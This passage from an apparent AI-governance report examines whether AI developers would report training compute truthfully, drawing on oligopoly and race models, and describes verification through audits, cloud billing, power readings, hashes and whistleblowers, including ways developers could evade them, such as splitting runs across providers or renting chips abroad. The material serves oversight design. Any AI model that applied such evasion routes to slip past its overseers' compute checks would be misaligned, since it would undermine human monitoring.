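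## Whether rivals would report truthfully, and how a figure could be checked

A law can require a developer to report a planned run, but the developer still chooses the figure it reports. Economists have studied the same problem among ordinary competitors and found that a promise to share information can be worthless if nobody can check it. Training compute is easier to check than most business secrets, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

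### Why an unchecked report may convey nothing

Suppose developers B and C are each deciding how much compute to buy for their next models. If C believes that B has found a much more efficient way to train, C expects to win fewer customers and buys less compute. B therefore gains by claiming to have such a method, whether or not it has one. C understands this and ignores the claim, even when it is true.

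Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proved that competitors who can send misleading information will always do so. In the model, two firms know their own production costs, announce them to each other and then decide how much to produce. A firm with low costs will produce a lot and push down the price, so its rival does better by producing less. Each firm would therefore announce the lowest possible cost to get its rival to produce less.

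Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss creates the opposite temptation. If the limit is 0.70, B might reach 0.69 but report 0.72 to keep its run going. If C is really at 0.72 and reports that number, whoever receives the two reports cannot tell which developer should have stopped.

If the same figure goes to rivals and to whoever enforces the limit, B can't use it both to discourage C and to keep its own run going. Reporting 0.69 might discourage C but would stop B's run, while reporting 0.72 would keep the run going but encourage C. Using the same figure for both helps a little, but B can still choose whichever lie benefits it more.

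Ziv's result depends on conditions that only partly fit frontier developers. The firms in the model meet once, while developers deal with each other for years and could shut out a proven liar. False statements can also be illegal. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, showed that the result holds for any fixed number of rounds of talk but can fail when the firms' costs are related. Developers hire one another's engineers and buy similar chips, so their progress is related, and C has some idea of what B could have achieved.

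The most important condition is that nobody can verify the reports. Goltsman and Pavlov describe earlier research in which firms could hide their costs but not misstate them, and every firm ended up disclosing. The same reasoning applies to a limit. A developer far below the limit proves its figure to show that it has nothing to hide. Developers closer to the limit then do the same to avoid being grouped with those who stay silent, until only developers over the limit have a reason to say nothing. A reliable check would therefore discourage developers from withholding their figures as well as from misstating them.

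### A third party that rewards honesty

Even when reports can't be checked, a third party can sometimes make honesty profitable by controlling what each firm learns in return. Goltsman and Pavlov give an example with two firms selling the same product, whose price is 3 minus their combined output. Each firm has a production cost of either 0 or 2 per unit and knows only its own cost.

Suppose each firm can make at most 0.8 units and has an 80% chance of having low costs. A low-cost firm always produces 0.8. A high-cost firm produces a third of a unit if it knows its rival also has high costs, but only 0.1 if it believes its rival has low costs. The high-cost firm is the one tempted to lie, because if it claims low costs, a high-cost rival that believes the claim will produce only 0.1.

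Now suppose the firms report privately to a third party, which makes an announcement only if both report high costs and otherwise says nothing. A high-cost firm's expected profit is then:

| How the firms share | Honest report | False report of low costs |
|---|---|---|
| They tell each other directly | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| They tell the third party | 0.030 | 0.029 |

A false report still scares a high-cost rival, but the third party will stay silent whatever the rival's costs are, so the liar no longer learns them. It has to choose its output without that information, and in this example it loses slightly more by doing so than it gains from the lie. If the chance of low costs fell below about 75%, lying would be profitable again.

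Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that regulators should consider honesty as well as collusion when deciding whether competitors may exchange individual or pooled figures. They cite two historians of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936, who suggest that it may have kept members' data confidential partly so that members would report honestly.

Publishing only the total training compute would not reward honest reporting. If a developer that used 10 units reports 4 and the published total is 14, it can subtract the 4 and learn that the others used 10, so it misleads them without losing any information itself. To reward honesty, the third party would have to make what a developer receives depend on what it reports, for example by comparing it only with developers that report runs of similar size. A developer that understated its run would then be compared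 with the wrong group. This works only if developers value the comparison, and with four or five contributors, there may be no other run of similar size.

### Would accurate figures make a race safer?

An honest report can still do harm if it persuades a rival to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

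score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. If its safety level is 0.8, the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

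| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but no reporting scheme could produce it, since developers know a good deal about their own capabilities. A scheme would move them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That makes a disaster more likely in the first two rows and less likely in the last, where the teams are less concerned about losing and precautions reduce a lead by more.

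Whether learning a rival's capability raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on how close the race is. In the middle row, if two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5 and each knows only its own, the leader expects to win comfortably and chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it learns how close the other team is, it cuts safety to 0.1 to stay in front, and the risk rises from 20% to 90%. But if the second team's capability were 0.5, learning this would let the leader take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 20% to zero.

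In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that assumption with an element of luck. A team's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness (m):

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. When m is extremely high, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. As m falls, cutting corners gives less advantage, so teams that know they are close have less reason to do it. With high enmity and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is the safer condition when m is below about 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

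The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about public information mainly because they differ on how likely a small lead is to decide the race. It is hard to say which better describes frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to be decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and developers can predict what more effort will achieve, which fits models trained by familiar methods on ever more compute. But leading developers often overtake each other, and a company whose release comes second can still sell its model and try again, so a small lead rarely decides who wins. If developers came to believe that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead for good, they would be in the more dangerous kind of race.

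Both models also assume that teams make one choice, cannot agree on limits and know that the information is true. In practice, secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

### False beliefs and secret acceleration

Rivals also race when they wrongly believe they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb, which the United States pressed on with partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

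In the second case, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, hoping that the United States would give up trying to compete. Ziv's model predicts this kind of bluff, but the United States responded by quickly building more missiles of its own. The US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

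Accurate information has started races too. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. The paper selected these cases to fit the model, so they illustrate it without testing it.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired about 338 participants in a simple race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Participants tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. They were more likely to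 switch to safe development after their opponent made a safe move.

This suggests that reports of a rival's precautions could calm a race even where reports of its lead would not. But the evidence is tentative. These patterns emerged from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses failed, and the players were not running AI companies. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

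Once developers have agreed to slow down, each needs a different kind of information, namely whether the others are keeping to the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed between those limits. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid it by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which is called pacing.

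If each firm sees the other's models only when they are released, one of them can race in secret until then:

secret lead = delay before release × (1 − speed of safety research)

Anthropic's published losses suggested a delay of roughly three months in seeing a rival's progress. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that stopped pacing would gain 1.5 months of full-speed progress before its rival could react. Whether this ruins the agreement depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms will not pace however quickly they can see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they can pace despite any delay. In between, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten it.

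Better information makes pacing possible in this model but does not guarantee it, because two firms that both expect a race will still race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rivals would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

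An alert disclosing only that a developer has passed an agreed limit would provide the useful information without revealing the size of the leader's lead, which is the most dangerous detail to share. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts corners when it learns that its lead is small.

### What 20,000 chips could have done

Belfield's list would let an official compare a declared run with the most its cluster could do. An auditor with access to the logs can make that check much tighter. Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the logs show that the chips averaged 40% of that speed:

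20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer reports a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it must account for the other 1.7 × 10²⁵. It might have an honest explanation such as this one, in which the amounts are invented:

| Use of the chips | FLOP | Evidence an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| The reported run | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Training logs and saved checkpoints |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | The settings in the training code |
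| An attempt that failed and restarted | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | Error logs from the days before the restart |
| Small experiments | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | The cluster's list of jobs |
| Serving customers | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | Records of customer requests |
| Total | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | |

The rules for counting compute determine whether some of these belong in the reported figure, but the auditor needs to see all of them. A large entry without supporting evidence, such as "experiments" with no matching jobs on the cluster's list, would warrant more questions.

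The calculation detects exaggeration more reliably than understatement. Even at full speed for all 60 days, these chips could not have exceeded about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer that claimed 2 × 10²⁶ on this cluster would be exaggerating. A low figure can always be true if the chips were less busy than the auditor thinks. At an average of 23% of maximum speed, the cluster would have performed only 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and there would be no discrepancy. The auditor should therefore measure the average speed instead of assuming one. The maximum speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

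The audit fails worst when the developer uses chips the auditor doesn't know about. If the developer rented another 20,000 chips abroad for the same 60 days, its true total could be twice as high, but the records at the first site would look normal. A developer can also split one run between several sites, start it before the audited period, or buy training text that another company generated with its own model and chips.

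Financial records offer some protection. At $2 per chip-hour, a rate assumed for illustration, the rented chips would cost:

20,000 × 24 × 60 × $2 = $57.6 million

An auditor who asked for every invoice from cloud companies and chip suppliers would have a good chance of noticing a payment that size. The auditor would have a harder time if a partner or investor had supplied the chips for free.

### What a cloud provider can see

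Companies that supply computing power to developers have their own records of how much they supplied. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what these "compute providers" could confirm without reading a customer's code or data:

| Type of record | What it contains | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | The chips a customer used and for how long | Yes | Only with great difficulty, if at all |
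| The whole cluster | Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data and settings | No, and most cannot inspect it | Not relevant |

Billing records alone give an upper limit on the customer's compute with that provider. A provider that also measures how busy the chips are can make a closer estimate.

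The other records help show what kind of work the chips were doing. A large pretraining run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data between them in recognisable patterns and exchanges little with the internet, whereas serving customers involves requests from outside. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software using such measurements was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs.

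That accuracy would be too low for automatic accusations. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of them frontier training runs, and its software wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 50 jobs by mistake, along with the 10 frontier runs. Heim and colleagues also warn that real customers' jobs vary more than those in the experiments, and that some customers may deliberately disguise theirs. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, then using the software to decide which declarations need a closer look.

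A developer could still divide a run between two providers, each of which would see only half. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report to the authorities. To detect this, providers would need to send records in a common format to one place, where they could be added together. Providers should also report how fast a customer is using compute, because a customer using enough chips to reach a threshold within weeks deserves attention even if it leaves before crossing that threshold.

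A bigger problem is that the records may not be independent. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the provider and the developer are the same company, and the records come from the company being checked. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover this internal use, but an outsider would then have to inspect the records at the source.

Other developers rent computing from companies that compete with them. Anthropic has used Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI has used Microsoft's. Some employees of these providers may therefore already be able to see roughly how much computing a rival uses, even if a reporting scheme keeps that figure secret. Providers should send the records straight to the third party and keep them from the staff who develop their own models.

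### Checking without revealing the model

Rival governments would want stronger proof than a company's own logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how governments might get it while models, data and code stay secret. It divides the task into checking that the runs a developer declares happened as described and checking that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it.

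They propose six methods, any of which could in principle do the whole job:

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips are doing.
2. Devices on the cables between chips intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the declared run.
3. Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, while a separate group of trusted chips repeats parts of the run to see whether the results match.
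4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies collect evidence of their own.

Reading a power meter is an example of the third method. If each of the 20,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses 30 megawatts, or 43,200 megawatt-hours over 60 days. A reading of 64,800 megawatt-hours would suggest that the chips had run for 90 days. Power use doesn't show whether the chips were training or doing other work, so the trusted chips also repeat some of the declared calculations.

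Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could offer some assurance soon, because they need no new technology. The devices and chip features still needed substantial research when the paper appeared in July 2025, and until that research was done, a determined government could probably get around them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount of compute, how it is divided between training and other uses, and where it is located among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. Under one arrangement it considers promising, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm that the notice existed before giving developers access to the chips. The brief warns that developers could avoid some hardware checks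 by renting data centre capacity in another country.

Experts the board consulted disagreed widely about building checks into AI hardware for use between governments. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The board suggests starting with developers' own reports and cryptographic audit trails, records that nobody can alter without detection.

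Such a trail can support staged disclosure. Before a run, the developer writes down its planned compute, adds a long random number and calculates a "hash" of the two, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the original. It gives the third party only the code, which keeps the plan secret. When the run ends, the developer reveals the plan and the random number, and anyone with the code can check that they match it and that the plan hasn't been changed. A false plan would also match its hash, so somebody still has to compare the plan with how the chips were used.

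Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a chip. Both sides have inspected the program, but only one can see the data it processes. A developer could feed in its training logs, and the third party would learn only whether the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Recent chips already have this feature, though the board doubts that it would withstand every government-level attack.

A group of companies could start with simpler checks than rival governments need, because an auditor can visit a company's offices and courts can punish false records.

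| Method | Usable now? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor compares logs with chip and financial records | Yes, with the developer's permission | Undeclared sites, or logs that were false from the start |
| Providers confirm chips and hours | Yes | Several providers, or a developer that owns its data centres |
| Hashes of plans and logs | Yes | The original entry may be false |
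| Confidential computing | For limited calculations | False input, or a very skilled attacker |
| Power sensors and devices on cables | Ordinary power readings only | The stronger versions need more development |
| New security features inside chips | No | Years of design, and older chips may need replacing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Staff may lie, know too little or be afraid to speak |

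The checks in the first three rows are enough to start a scheme for reporting training compute. Together they would make a large false report risky, because the developer would have to keep its logs, invoices and providers' records consistent, but it could still easily understate its compute by a small amount.

### Safety findings that a compute check would miss

Even a perfect compute record would not show that a developer had left out a dangerous test result. Training Company A's unfinished model takes the same number of operations whether or not the model can help a novice make a virus, and whether or not the testers report what they find.

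An auditor looking for missing findings needs the full list of tests, including those the developer planned and then cancelled, just as METR needed confidential evidence to catch Anthropic's understatement. The auditor should also be able to run its own tests on saved checkpoints, so the scheme would have to require developers to keep some from each stage of training. If A reported no dangerous ability in June but the auditor found one in the June checkpoint, A would have to explain why its testers had missed it.

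Staff may know about a result that never reached the files. Suppose 20 employees know that managers have suppressed a finding and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If only three employees know the secret, the chance falls to 14%. The real chances are not independent, because one dismissal can frighten all the employees at once. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October feared this effect. A company that wanted to hide a finding would also keep the group small. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are.

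A scheme can improve those odds by requiring at least two teams to see every serious test result, and by letting their members contact the third party without going through a manager. It would also need to protect employees who report honest but mistaken suspicions, since someone who has seen only part of the evidence can rarely be certain.
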